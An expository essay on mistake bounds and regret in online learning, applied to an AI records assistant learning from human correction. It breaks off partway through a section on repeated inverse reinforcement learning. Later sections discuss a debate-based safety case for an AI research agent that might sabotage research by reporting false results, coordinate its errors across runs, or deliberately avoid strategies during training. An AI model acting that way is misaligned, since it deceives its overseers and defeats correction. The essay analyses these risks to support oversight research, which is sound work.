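# Mistake bounds and regret as guarantees for learning from human oversight

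## Mistakes and regret: the basic results of online learning

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies learners that act while they are still learning. The learner answers one case at a time, finds out the right answer after each one, and adjusts. There is no separate training period, so every mistake counts. Theorists in this field prove two main kinds of guarantee. A mistake bound limits the total number of mistakes the learner makes, however long it runs. A regret bound limits how much worse the learner does than a chosen standard, usually the best rule on a fixed list. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, trace the study of regret to Blackwell, Hannan and others in the 1950s; computer scientists took up the subject in the 1980s.

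An AI system that people correct as it works is a learner of this kind. Suppose a records assistant will approve or refuse 1,000,000 requests to see a hospital's files. Its designers have given it 1,024 candidate rules. There might be one rule for each way of answering ten yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether an insurer may see a diagnosis or a relative may see a discharge letter, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The designers do not know which rule the hospital's staff would want, so the assistant has to learn it from corrections.

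### The protocol

Each decision, with the feedback that follows it, is a round, and $T$ stands for the number of rounds. A round has four steps:

1. A case $x_t$ arrives, here a request.
2. The system acts: it approves or refuses.
3. The overseer, the person who gives the feedback, reveals the right answer $y_t$.
4. The system suffers a loss of 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, and updates.

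Online learning theory makes no assumption about where the cases come from, whereas classical statistics assumes they are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. An adversary, an imagined opponent who wants the learner to fail, may choose each case after watching everything the learner has done so far. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) gives the example of spam filtering, where spammers adapt to the filter. People who want files they should not have would presumably adapt to the records assistant too. The protocol assumes much more about the overseer, who must answer correctly and immediately in every round. The results change if answers are late, missing or wrong.

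Some restriction on the answers is also necessary. An overseer free to answer anything could wait for each action and then declare the opposite right, so the assistant would be wrong every time. Theorists avoid this problem in one of two ways. In the realizable case, they assume that some rule in the learner's class agrees with all the feedback. In the agnostic case, they drop that assumption and ask only that the learner do nearly as well as the best rule in the class.

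### Halving the list of rules

In the realizable case, one of the 1,024 rules matches every answer the overseer will ever give. The assistant can therefore discard any rule that has disagreed with the overseer. If it then follows an arbitrary remaining rule, each mistake eliminates at least that rule, so it could make as many as 1,023 mistakes before only the correct one is left.

Taking a vote does far better. The halving algorithm does whatever the majority of surviving rules recommend. When the majority is wrong, at least half of the survivors go. After $M$ mistakes at most $N/2^M$ of the original $N$ rules remain, and the right rule is always among them, so $1 \le N/2^M$ and therefore

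$$M \le \log_2 N.$$

With 1,024 rules, the assistant makes at most 10 mistakes, however many requests it decides. Littlestone (1988) gave this proof in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* and observed that it still works if the learner eliminates rules only after a mistake. An overseer could therefore stay silent whenever the assistant is right, provided that silence reliably means approval.

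The bound does not limit when the mistakes happen. Littlestone pointed out that an adversary can repeat one familiar case as often as it likes before introducing cases the learner does not know how to answer. The records assistant could decide 900,000 requests without an error and still make all ten mistakes later. A long run without errors is therefore weak evidence that learning is over, unless we know something about how varied the requests were.

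Halving also has a practical drawback, because the algorithm must keep the whole list of rules and evaluate it every round. Suppose the right rule is to refuse a request if it carries any of three warning flags, but the designers don't know which three of 1,000 possible flags matter. There are about 166 million such rules. Halving would make at most 27 mistakes but would have to evaluate all of them. Littlestone's own algorithm, Winnow, keeps only 1,000 weights, one per flag, and raises or zeroes some of them after each mistake. Its bound for $k$ relevant flags out of $n$ is $2k\log_2 n + 2$, which comes to 61 mistakes here. The higher bound seems worth accepting for such a large reduction in storage and computation.

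### The Littlestone dimension

The number $\log_2 N$ depends only on the length of the list, which can be a poor guide to how hard the rules are to tell apart. Suppose there are 1,024 rules, and each approves a different record and refuses all the others. The majority vote is to refuse, and the first time this is wrong, the mistake identifies the rule, so the learner makes at most one mistake. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that the same holds for an infinite class of this form, with one rule for each point on the real line.

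To find the exact number of mistakes, Littlestone looked at the problem from the adversary's side. Suppose that requests have a sensitivity grade of 1, 2 or 3 and that there are four candidate rules: approve nothing, approve grade 1 only, approve grades 1 and 2, approve everything. The adversary opens with a request of grade 2 and picks its next case according to the answer:

| Right answer on grade 2 | Next case | Right answer on it | Rule that fits both answers |
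|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Grade 1 | Refuse | Approve nothing |
| Refuse | Grade 1 | Approve | Approve grade 1 only |
| Approve | Grade 3 | Refuse | Approve grades 1 and 2 |
| Approve | Grade 3 | Approve | Approve everything |

This is a mistake tree of depth 2. Each node holds a case, its two branches are the two possible answers, and for every path from top to bottom, some rule in the class agrees with all the answers. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of its deepest complete mistake tree. The name came later than the idea, and *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) credits the name to a 2009 paper by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz.

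The dimension is a lower bound on mistakes because an adversary can force any deterministic learner to err at every level of the tree. The adversary presents the case at the top, waits for the learner's prediction, declares the opposite answer right, and moves down the branch for that answer, repeating these steps at each level. At the bottom, there is still a rule that fits every answer the adversary has given.

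The Littlestone dimension is also an upper bound on the number of mistakes, because a variant of halving that Littlestone called the standard optimal algorithm never makes more mistakes than that. On each case, the algorithm splits the surviving rules into those that would approve and those that would refuse, and predicts the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension, even if that group has fewer rules. Suppose the survivors have dimension $d$. If both groups also had dimension $d$, putting the current case on top of their two trees would give a tree of depth $d+1$ for the survivors, a contradiction. So at most one group has dimension $d$, and if there is one, the algorithm predicts its answer. After a mistake, only the other group survives, with dimension at most $d-1$. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, so the total number of mistakes is at most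 the dimension of the original set of rules.

Plain halving sometimes makes more mistakes than the optimal algorithm. Littlestone built a class of nine rules on eight cases where halving can make three mistakes and the optimal algorithm never makes more than two. But computing the dimension of every group of rules that might survive takes a lot of computation, and Sutherland and Hu (2025) warn in their lecture notes, *Online Learning*, that the optimal algorithm may be very hard to implement. The records assistant gains nothing from using it if the ten policy questions are independent of one another. An adversary can then raise each question once and contradict the assistant's answer each time, so the dimension is exactly 10 and halving is already optimal.

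Some very simple classes have infinite dimension. Suppose every request has a sensitivity score between 0 and 1, and each rule approves the requests whose score falls below a cutoff. In each round, the adversary presents a request whose score is the midpoint of the interval where the cutoff may still lie, then declares the learner's prediction wrong. This halves the interval but never eliminates it, so the adversary can force a mistake in every round forever, while some cutoff still fits all the answers given so far.

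The difficulty comes from the adversary's control over the cases. If the scores came independently from a fixed distribution, few of them would land in the narrow gap where the cutoff was still in doubt. The number of mistakes would then depend on a different measure, the VC dimension (the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination). *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) uses cutoffs, whose VC dimension is 1, to illustrate the disparity between the two settings. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) reports that a learner who can choose the order of the cases needs to make at most two mistakes. *Online learning of smooth functions on ℝ* (Geneson, Singh and Wang, 2026) shows that an adversary can also force unlimited loss in numerical prediction, even when the target function is smooth, by jumping ever further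 from the cases already seen. For some of these function classes, the loss becomes finite if each new case must lie within distance 1 of an earlier one.

For cutoffs, infinite dimension may matter less in a real system than it first appears. Littlestone showed that with 1,024 cutoffs on a scale of 1,023 steps, the best learner makes exactly 10 mistakes in the worst case, and each further binary digit of precision adds only one. To force a million mistakes, an adversary would need scores written to about a million binary digits. But any richer class that contains cutoffs of unlimited precision also has infinite dimension, and it has no worst-case mistake bound without some limit on the cases or their precision.

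### Regret, and the Hedge algorithm

A hospital's staff will probably make exceptions to every one of 1,024 written rules. Halving then fails badly, because it permanently discards the best rule the first time that rule's answer differs from the overseer's, and it may eventually have no rules left.

A milder penalty repairs this. Give every rule a weight of 1, follow the weighted majority, and multiply the weight of each wrong rule by some factor $\beta$ below 1. If the best rule makes $m^*$ mistakes, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the weighted vote makes at most

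$$\frac{\log_2 N + m^*\log_2(1/\beta)}{\log_2\frac{2}{1+\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 1/2$ and a best rule that errs 1,000 times, the records assistant errs at most 2,433 times. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the multiple of $m^*$ in the bound falls towards 2, but never below it.

No deterministic method can guarantee a factor below 2 in general. Shalev-Shwartz recounts an argument by Thomas Cover that needs only two rules, "approve everything" and "refuse everything". The adversary contradicts the assistant in all $T$ rounds. Whatever the sequence of answers, one of the two rules is right at least half the time, so the assistant makes at least $T/2$ more mistakes than that rule.

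That gap is the regret: the system's total loss minus the total loss of a comparator, here the best of the $N$ rules in hindsight. If $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss of rule $i$ in round $t$ and $\ell_t$ the loss of the system,

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t - \min_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_{i,t}.$$

The goal is sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per round tends to zero. A learner that achieves this is called "no-regret". Cover's argument rules this out for deterministic learners, but a learner can get around it by making random choices. The adversary may know the learner's method and all its past random choices, but must fix the right answer before seeing the current choice. The guarantee then applies to expected loss.

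Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, introduced the standard algorithm under the name Hedge; it is also known as multiplicative weights. Each rule starts with weight 1. In each round the system picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and does what that rule recommends. After the overseer's answer it updates every weight:

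$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{-\eta\, \ell_{i,t}}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how harshly a mistake counts against a rule.

The proof follows the total weight $W$, which starts at $N$. Write $L^*$ for the loss of the best rule and $\hat L$ for the expected loss of the system. At the end $W$ is at least the weight of the best rule alone, $e^{-\eta L^*}$, so the logarithm of $W$ has fallen by at most $\eta L^* + \ln N$. In each round, meanwhile, the logarithm of $W$ falls by at least $\eta$ times the system's expected loss in that round, less a correction of $\eta^2/8$. (The correction comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random variables with a limited range.) Over $T$ rounds the fall is therefore at least $\eta\hat L - \eta^2T/8$. Put the two together and divide by $\eta$:

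$$\hat L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small $\eta$ makes the system slow to abandon bad rules, and a large one makes it overreact to single answers. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which gives

$$\hat L - L^* \le \sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

For the records assistant, $\eta$ is about 0.0074, so one mistake reduces a rule's weight by less than one per cent. The regret is at most about 1,862, or fewer than two extra mistakes per thousand requests. This bound uses the constant from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi; the original bound of Freund and Schapire would give about 3,730.

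Variants of the theorem cover three other situations. One bounds the actual number of mistakes, which may exceed the expected number if the coin flips are unlucky. Another applies when the designers don't know $T$ in advance, and it shrinks $\eta$ as the rounds go by. The third applies when the designers know that some rule on the list is nearly right. Freund and Schapire proved a much smaller bound for that case, $\sqrt{2\tilde L\ln N} + \ln N$, where $\tilde L$ is an upper limit, known in advance, on the best rule's loss.

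| What is known about the 1,024 rules | Method | Guarantee over 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One rule fits every answer | Halving | At most 10 mistakes |
| The best rule makes at most 1,000 mistakes | Hedge, tuned to that limit | Expected regret at most about 125 |
| Nothing | Hedge | Expected regret at most about 1,862 |
| Nothing | Hedge | Actual regret at most about 3,379, with 99% probability |
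| Nothing, and $T$ is also unknown | Hedge with a shrinking rate | Expected regret at most about 3,724 |

Regret is measured relative to the best rule on the list, so a small regret can still mean many mistakes if every rule on the list is bad. If the best of the 1,024 rules disagrees with the overseer on 200,000 requests, a regret of 1,862 allows the assistant 201,862 mistakes.

### Why regret of order √T is unavoidable

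No algorithm can bring 1,862 down to something like 10 in the worst case. Suppose that the overseer answers each request by tossing a fair coin. Whatever the assistant does, it will be wrong 500,000 times on average. But even if the only rules are "approve everything" and "refuse everything", whichever turns out better in hindsight makes on average about 399 fewer mistakes than that, because the number of heads in $T$ tosses typically differs from $T/2$ by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{T}$.

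With more rules, one of them is more likely to get lucky. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that if $N$ rules answer by independent coin flips, the expected lead of the luckiest approaches $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ as $T$ and $N$ grow. Hedge's upper bound is the same expression. With 1,024 such rules and a million rounds, the expected lead is about 1,620, so Hedge's bound of 1,862 cannot be improved much.

The example is unusual because it contains nothing to learn, and the rule that looks best at the end would do no better than chance on the next request. Regret this large can therefore come more from the comparator's luck than from any failing of the learner. When some rule really is good, the bound of 125 in the table is more realistic.

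For infinite classes, the best achievable regret also depends on the Littlestone dimension $d$. Shalev-Shwartz gives an upper bound on regret of order $\sqrt{d\,T\ln T}$ and a lower bound of order $\sqrt{d\,T}$. The upper bound comes from running Hedge over a large but finite set of simulated learners. Each runs the standard optimal algorithm but overrides it in at most $d$ rounds fixed in advance, and for any rule in the class, one of these learners reproduces that rule's answers. With $d = 10$ and a million rounds, the regret is at most about 7,900. However, the set may then have about $10^{54}$ members, so the result shows what is possible in principle but does not provide a practical algorithm.

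Sublinear regret is thus achievable against an unrestricted adversary exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) adds a more recent result that the weaker condition of finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary chooses only the distribution from which each case is drawn, and that distribution does not concentrate too heavily on any small set of cases.

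### When actions change later cases

Hedge's guarantee holds even when an adversary reacts to the system's past actions, but it compares the rules only on the cases that arose. If the assistant wrongly releases a file and this leads to many follow-up requests, the rule used for comparison is scored on those requests too, even though it would never have caused them. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi remark that the prediction model lacks states to describe how a decision-maker's actions affect what comes next.

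The usual model with states is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The horizon, written $H$, is the number of steps in one task or episode, and the value of a policy is its expected total reward over those steps. Regret in an MDP is the value of a comparator policy minus the value of the system's own policy, summed over the episodes. For the records assistant, the state could be a list of who already holds which files, and an episode could be one applicant's series of $H$ requests. A wrong approval at the first step then does more harm than a single mistake, because every later decision in the episode starts from a state that a better policy would have avoided.

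## Writing down what the guarantee promises

Suppose a supplier tells the hospital that its records assistant has "regret of at most 1,862". The hospital does not know which rule the supplier measured against, whether a wrong release counts for more than a wrong refusal, or how many requests the figure covers. The number means little until the supplier states these things in writing, and even then it leaves some questions open.

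### The comparator

The Hedge guarantee compares the assistant with the best single rule out of 1,024. A stricter supplier could use the overseer's answers as the comparator instead. That comparator has zero loss, so regret equals the number of mistakes. Halving provides a guarantee against this comparator, but only if some rule on the list fits every answer.

A comparator that may change lies between these two. Suppose that insurers send a tenth of all requests, and that halfway through the million requests the staff reverse their policy on insurers. Every fixed rule is then wrong about insurers in one half or the other, which costs it 50,000 mistakes, and ordinary Hedge could make 51,862 without breaking its guarantee. Regret against a comparator that may change a limited number of times is called tracking regret. To allow for one change, the designers can list every schedule made up of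 a first rule, a second rule and a changeover point. There are about $10^{12}$ such schedules. One of them matches the staff exactly, and Hedge's regret grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length, so the assistant would make at most about 3,720 mistakes on average. (Efficient algorithms come close to this without storing a trillion weights.)

A richer comparator strengthens the guarantee but also raises the regret bound. Here the trade is clearly worthwhile, but a hospital whose policy never changed would have doubled its regret bound without any benefit.

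### Mistakes, their cost and the period covered

Regret is a sum of shortfalls, so it doesn't distinguish serious mistakes from a larger number of small ones. A total of 1,862 could come from 1,862 files handled entirely wrongly, or from 186,200 decisions that were each one per cent worse than they should have been. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) makes this objection and adds that even an algorithm with the best possible regret may make infinitely many serious mistakes if it runs forever, because the permitted total keeps growing.

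The alternative in that paper's title is a PAC bound, short for "probably approximately correct". It fixes a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and limits, with high probability, the number of episodes in which the system's policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. Shortfalls within the tolerance don't count as mistakes, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ a system could lose 10,000 units over a million episodes without one recorded mistake. Many PAC algorithms do stop learning once they are within tolerance. The paper proposes Uniform-PAC, a single bound that holds for every tolerance at once and also implies low regret.

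The basic theorems count every error as 1, even when some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose a wrong refusal wastes an hour of staff time and a wrong release does harm equivalent to 500 hours. Hedge needs losses between 0 and 1, so the designers divide every loss by 500 and multiply the bound by 500 at the end. The limit of 1,862 becomes about 931,000 hours. This guarantees very little, because an assistant that refused every request could never lose more than 1,000,000 hours.

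The designers also need to state the period the guarantee covers. Halving's limit of ten mistakes holds forever, but the designers tune Hedge's learning rate to a particular $T$. If they choose the rate for 1,000,000 requests, the limit after the first 10,000 is about 940 extra mistakes, or nearly one in every ten requests. If the hospital keeps the same assistant for 10,000,000 requests, the limit reaches about 10,200 and rises by about 93 for every further 100,000. This growth is linear, so regret is no longer guaranteed to be sublinear unless the designers use the variant of Hedge with a shrinking rate.

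### Where the mistakes fall, and what happens when correction stops

If 1,500 of the million requests concern psychiatric records, the assistant could get every one of them wrong and still satisfy a regret bound of 1,862. If the designers know in advance that this group matters, they can run a separate copy of Hedge on it, which limits regret within the group to about 72. The bound on the total does not protect groups that the designers fail to identify.

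As with halving, the timing is open too, and the assistant could use up its whole allowance in one bad week.

These theorems also apply only while the overseer keeps answering. Suppose that after 900,000 requests the halving algorithm has settled seven of its ten policy questions, and the other three have never come up. With continued correction it can make at most one more mistake on each, because the correction settles the question. Now suppose the staff stop reviewing decisions, so the assistant stops learning. One of the three questions then starts to come up in 1% of requests, and the assistant has the wrong answer to it. Over the last 100,000 requests it makes 1,000 mistakes, where a corrected assistant would have made one.

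### External regret and policy regret

Theorists call the regret defined so far, which scores the comparator only on the cases that actually arose, external regret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that it is hard to interpret whenever the other side reacts. Write $X_t$ for the system's action in round $t$, and let the loss $f_t$ depend on every action so far. External regret against the best constant action is

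$$\max_{y}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t) - f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\right].$$

The subtracted term describes an odd situation, in which the adversary responds to everything the system did while the system somehow plays $y$ in secret. Arora and colleagues proposed a different measure, policy regret, which gives the comparator its own history:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

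If the adversary is oblivious, meaning that losses depend only on the current action, the two measures coincide.

Their proof that the measures can differ enormously uses an adversary who looks only at the first action. The first round costs nothing. If the system opened with one particular action, every later round costs 1 whatever it does; otherwise every later round costs 0. In the hospital, the first request might come from a thief. If the assistant approves it, the thief copies the entire archive and can leak any file at will, so every later decision counts as a failure. Suppose the assistant approves:

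| | First request | Each later request | Total over 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 0 | 1 | 999,999 |
| "Always refuse", scored on the assistant's history | 0 | 1 | 999,999 |
| "Always refuse", with its own history | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant's external regret, measured against the middle row, is zero, while its policy regret, measured against the bottom row, is 999,999. If the assistant had decided the first request by a fair coin toss, its external regret would still be zero and its expected policy regret would be about 500,000, which is linear in $T$.

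Randomizing does not solve the learner's problem. An adversary who knows the algorithm can make the learner's most likely first action the one that causes lasting losses. With two actions, the learner takes that action with probability at least one half. Both actions have zero loss in the first round, so the learner cannot tell them apart until it is too late to change the choice. Arora and colleagues concluded that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory.

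An algorithm can keep its external regret low by behaving badly. Arora and colleagues imagine an algorithm that finds an action after which the adversary always assigns every choice a loss of 1 in the next round. By repeating that action, the algorithm suffers the maximum loss but keeps its regret constant, because every competitor now does equally badly. A guarantee for a system that influences its own future cases should therefore specify which kind of regret it bounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise holds that external regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

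### When consequences wear off

Arora and colleagues obtained a positive result by limiting the adversary's memory. An adversary has memory $m$ if the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the previous $m$. The effects of any one action then disappear after $m$ rounds. Their method applies under bandit feedback, where the learner sees the loss of the action it took but not what the alternatives would have cost, and it wraps an ordinary learning algorithm in batches:

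1. Divide the rounds into batches of length $\tau$, longer than $m$.
2. At the start of a batch, ask the algorithm for an action and repeat it throughout the batch.
3. At the end, report the average loss of the batch to the algorithm as if it were a single round.

After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers nothing but the current action. The losses from then on are the ones the system would have suffered had it always played that action. Only the first $m$ rounds can mislead, so each batch adds at most $m$ to the regret, and there are about $T/\tau$ batches. If the original algorithm has regret at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

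$$\tau\, R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Longer batches reduce the middle term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For a base algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{J}$, the best batch length gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

Suppose the hospital has narrowed its choice to two rules and each decision affects the next ten requests. With EXP3, the standard bandit algorithm that Arora and colleagues use, and batches of about 345 requests, the limit over a million requests is about 87,000. With all 1,024 rules, the same formula gives a limit of more than a million, which is no guarantee over a million requests. Much of the reason is that, with bandit feedback, the assistant has to try each rule itself to find out what results it gives.

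Later work showed that better algorithms cannot avoid most of this loss. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proved that if losses may drift, an adversary with bounded memory can force policy regret of about $T^{2/3}$, even when the learner sees the loss of every action. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$. A switching cost is a mild kind of memory that adds a fixed loss each time the system changes its action. Switching costs leave the $\sqrt{T}$ rate intact with full information, but for bandit feedback, *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proved a lower bound of $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, for losses between 0 and 1. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (November 2026) settled the exact rate at $(T/\log T)^{2/3}$.

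Memory limits help less when the system chooses whole policies. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers an opponent who responds to the learner's last $m$ policies. The opponent's response settles once the learner has kept one policy for $m$ episodes, and policy regret evaluates each comparator policy against the response that policy would have produced. But *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proved that an opponent with a memory of 1 can force policy regret on the order of the smaller of the number of policies and the number of episodes. If a policy makes 20 yes-or-no choices, there are more than a million possible policies, so a million episodes may not be enough to learn anything useful.

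### Low stakes

In April 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a class of situations in which a regret bound would be worth having. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, later built an argument on this definition. A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. The comparator is an aligned model, one that acts as its overseers intend, and the goal is total utility within

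$$O(\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T})$$

of what the aligned model would achieve. Here $\rho$ is the most that any single decision can cost, and $k$ is the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up with the data. The bound means something only if $\rho k$, the damage the system can do before it is corrected, is small relative to everything at stake.

The definition of $\rho$ includes later consequences. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ in round $t$ and behaves as an aligned model in every round after that. Then $\rho$ is the largest possible difference between $U_t(y)$ and $U_t(y')$. Write $y_t$ for the actual output and $y^*_t$ for the aligned one. Since $U_t(y_t)$ already assumes aligned behaviour from round $t+1$ onwards, it equals $U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1})$, and so the whole shortfall breaks up into one term per decision:

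$$U_1(y^*_1) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\big].$$

An ordinary regret bound on these terms therefore covers the effects that external regret misses. In the thief example, the first decision alone can cause a loss of 999,999, so $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ is about a billion even with $k = 1$. The setting is therefore not low-stakes. If effects last only $m$ rounds, $\rho$ is at most $m+1$.

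The rate is $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $T^{2/3}$ because Christiano assumes that training can score each decision by its full consequences. He acknowledged that nobody can compute such scores exactly. The argument also holds only if the training method satisfies a regret bound, which has been proved for convex losses but not for neural networks.

How good the guarantee is depends heavily on $k$. The trivial bound is $\rho T$, since no system can do worse than lose $\rho$ on every decision. With constants dropped, and supposing that the million requests arrive evenly over a year:

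| Decisions before retraining catches up ($k$) | Time that takes | $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ | Share of the trivial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half a minute | $1{,}000\rho$ | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5 minutes | $10{,}000\rho$ | 1% |
| 100 | 53 minutes | $100{,}000\rho$ | 10% |
| 1,000 | 9 hours | $1{,}000{,}000\rho$ | 100% |

A hospital that retrained its assistant every night would get nothing from this bound in the first year. The share is $k/\sqrt{T}$, so with $k = 1{,}000$ it would fall to 1 per cent only after ten billion requests, which would take this hospital ten thousand years. Sharper results on delayed feedback give better guarantees, but a guarantee of this type still depends on fast correction.

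Christiano did not equate low stakes with safety, because a situation can deteriorate in thousands of small steps that people do not understand. He considered the low-stakes case separately because it isolates the problem of finding an objective that rewards the right behaviour from the problem of preventing rare disasters.

### Regret left over from training

In the comments under *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), a guide to his research plans, Christiano had already debated how far such a bound can be trusted. He proposed to train an assistant repeatedly on the judgements of a slower, more careful process made up of many calls to the assistant, with people involved at the lower levels. He hoped an online regret bound would ensure good average performance at each stage.

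A commenter asked whether the bound would also protect the system after deployment, since a system that had used up its permitted regret during training could accumulate very little afterwards, however much its inputs changed. Christiano answered that using up the regret was infeasible, because the developers would have to know the exact bound and find every possible mistake in advance. A system trained for a while and then deployed could perform arbitrarily badly until people gave it corrective data, which would generally be impossible after a catastrophic failure.

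The commenter replied that the bound was then hard to use. If a system's regret so far is 1,000 below the limit, it could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating the bound. Christiano accepted this, but he wanted the bound only for average performance over a long sequence, and 1,001 runs would still be a tiny fraction of the system's training.

The commenter then turned to the case where people have to supply the corrections. The regret that the bound still allowed might occur at any time after deployment, and the developers would need new human feedback to correct the system, which could be far too slow for a fast AI system. They would have to either wait and fall behind competitors or continue without enough oversight. Christiano agreed that this could happen, and said that it was true of any machine learning system, though an unaligned one could take its new training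 data directly from the world. He was fairly optimistic about avoiding the problem by breaking human judgements down into very simple questions, or by removing people from the process altogether. If his overall method worked at all, he thought the chance of this was better than even. Otherwise he saw no clear formal answer.

The commenter seems to have had the stronger argument about guarantees, and Christiano conceded most of the formal points. The regret not yet incurred may even understate the danger. Suppose the hospital's staff reverse their policy on insurers after 900,000 requests, and the assistant keeps following the old rule, making 10,000 mistakes in the last 100,000 requests. The old rule is still the best fixed rule over the whole period, with 10,000 errors against 90,000 for the new one, so the assistant's regret is zero. Christiano's argument excludes this case by assuming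 that one model in the comparison class does well on the entire sequence. The developers would have to defend that assumption separately, because no regret bound establishes it.

### A safety case that tolerates some errors

Buhl and colleagues show how a low-stakes guarantee might fit into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. They sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

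The developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a model that simulates human judgement decides who won, and the training rewards them accordingly. The safety case then rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the system errs in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Online training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher level, $\varepsilon$, throughout deployment.
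4. At that error rate, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the third claim, debate continues during deployment and evaluates every action the agent takes. The developers retrain the agent every $k$ steps with the same reward as before. The fourth claim depends on how the developers confine the agent. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. A separately trained checker then debates the paper several times. The company uses the paper only if it passes every time, and the developers reset the data centre.

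Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotage takes at least $Z$ bad actions rather than a single catastrophic error. They also assume, as a worst case, that a hostile and competent system has chosen and coordinated the errors that remain. The developers must then show that the agent cannot take $Z$ bad actions in one run.

A continuous version of the claim is a regret bound of order

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T.$$

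The added term comes from the imperfect training signal and grows linearly in $T$. With $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.001$, it contributes $1{,}000\rho$ over a million actions, compared with $10{,}000\rho$ from the other term. The two are equal at 100 million actions, after which the linear term is larger. The guaranteed loss per action never falls below $\rho\varepsilon'$, however long the developers keep correcting the system.

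Inferring what happens in a single run from the overall error rate looks like the weakest use of the bound. Suppose the agent takes a million actions in 100 runs of 10,000 each, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and that sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The average run contains 10 bad actions. If errors were independent, fewer than one run in a million would contain 30. But a hostile system would not spread its errors out, and the overall rate allows all 1,000 to fall in one run. Buhl and colleagues propose to calculate the expected number of bad actions from probability distributions over the error rate, which helps only if the rate holds within each run. They also acknowledge that the agent might coordinate across runs despite the resets, and that online training could make it more capable, so that it would need fewer actions for sabotage.

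That last possibility means the developers would have to keep re-estimating $Z$ while the system is in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on alignment safety cases in general for paying too little attention to hazards over a system's whole life, which other safety-critical industries consider as standard practice. Online training partly answers this criticism because it continues for as long as the system runs, but the developers also have to keep updating their estimate of what the system could do with its remaining errors.

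Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make the argument convincingly with current techniques. One large gap is that nobody yet knows how to rule out a model deliberately avoiding certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them. In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims both fail because a few errors could do serious damage before retraining had any effect. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying debate to candidate actions before the system carries them out, so that some errors would be corrected before they caused harm.

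## Counting corrections when the agent is learning what a person values

So far the records assistant has chosen among 1,024 rules that its designers wrote in advance. But hospital staff may decide by weighing a patient's privacy against the urgency of a request and the harm a delay could cause, rather than by following a rule. The same weights can lead to different answers in different situations. An assistant that learned the weights could handle requests that none of the written rules cover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring a person's reward function, a numerical measure of what the person values, from their behaviour.

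Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a problem about counting mistakes. An agent acts for the same person in a long series of tasks. The person's hidden reward, $\theta^*$, never changes, and each task adds a known reward of its own, $R$. For a self-driving car, $R$ might reward parking in a particular space, while $\theta^*$ covers courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers, which is hard to write down. Each round has four steps:

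1. A task arrives. The agent knows $R$ and how its actions will affect the world.
2. The agent proposes a policy.
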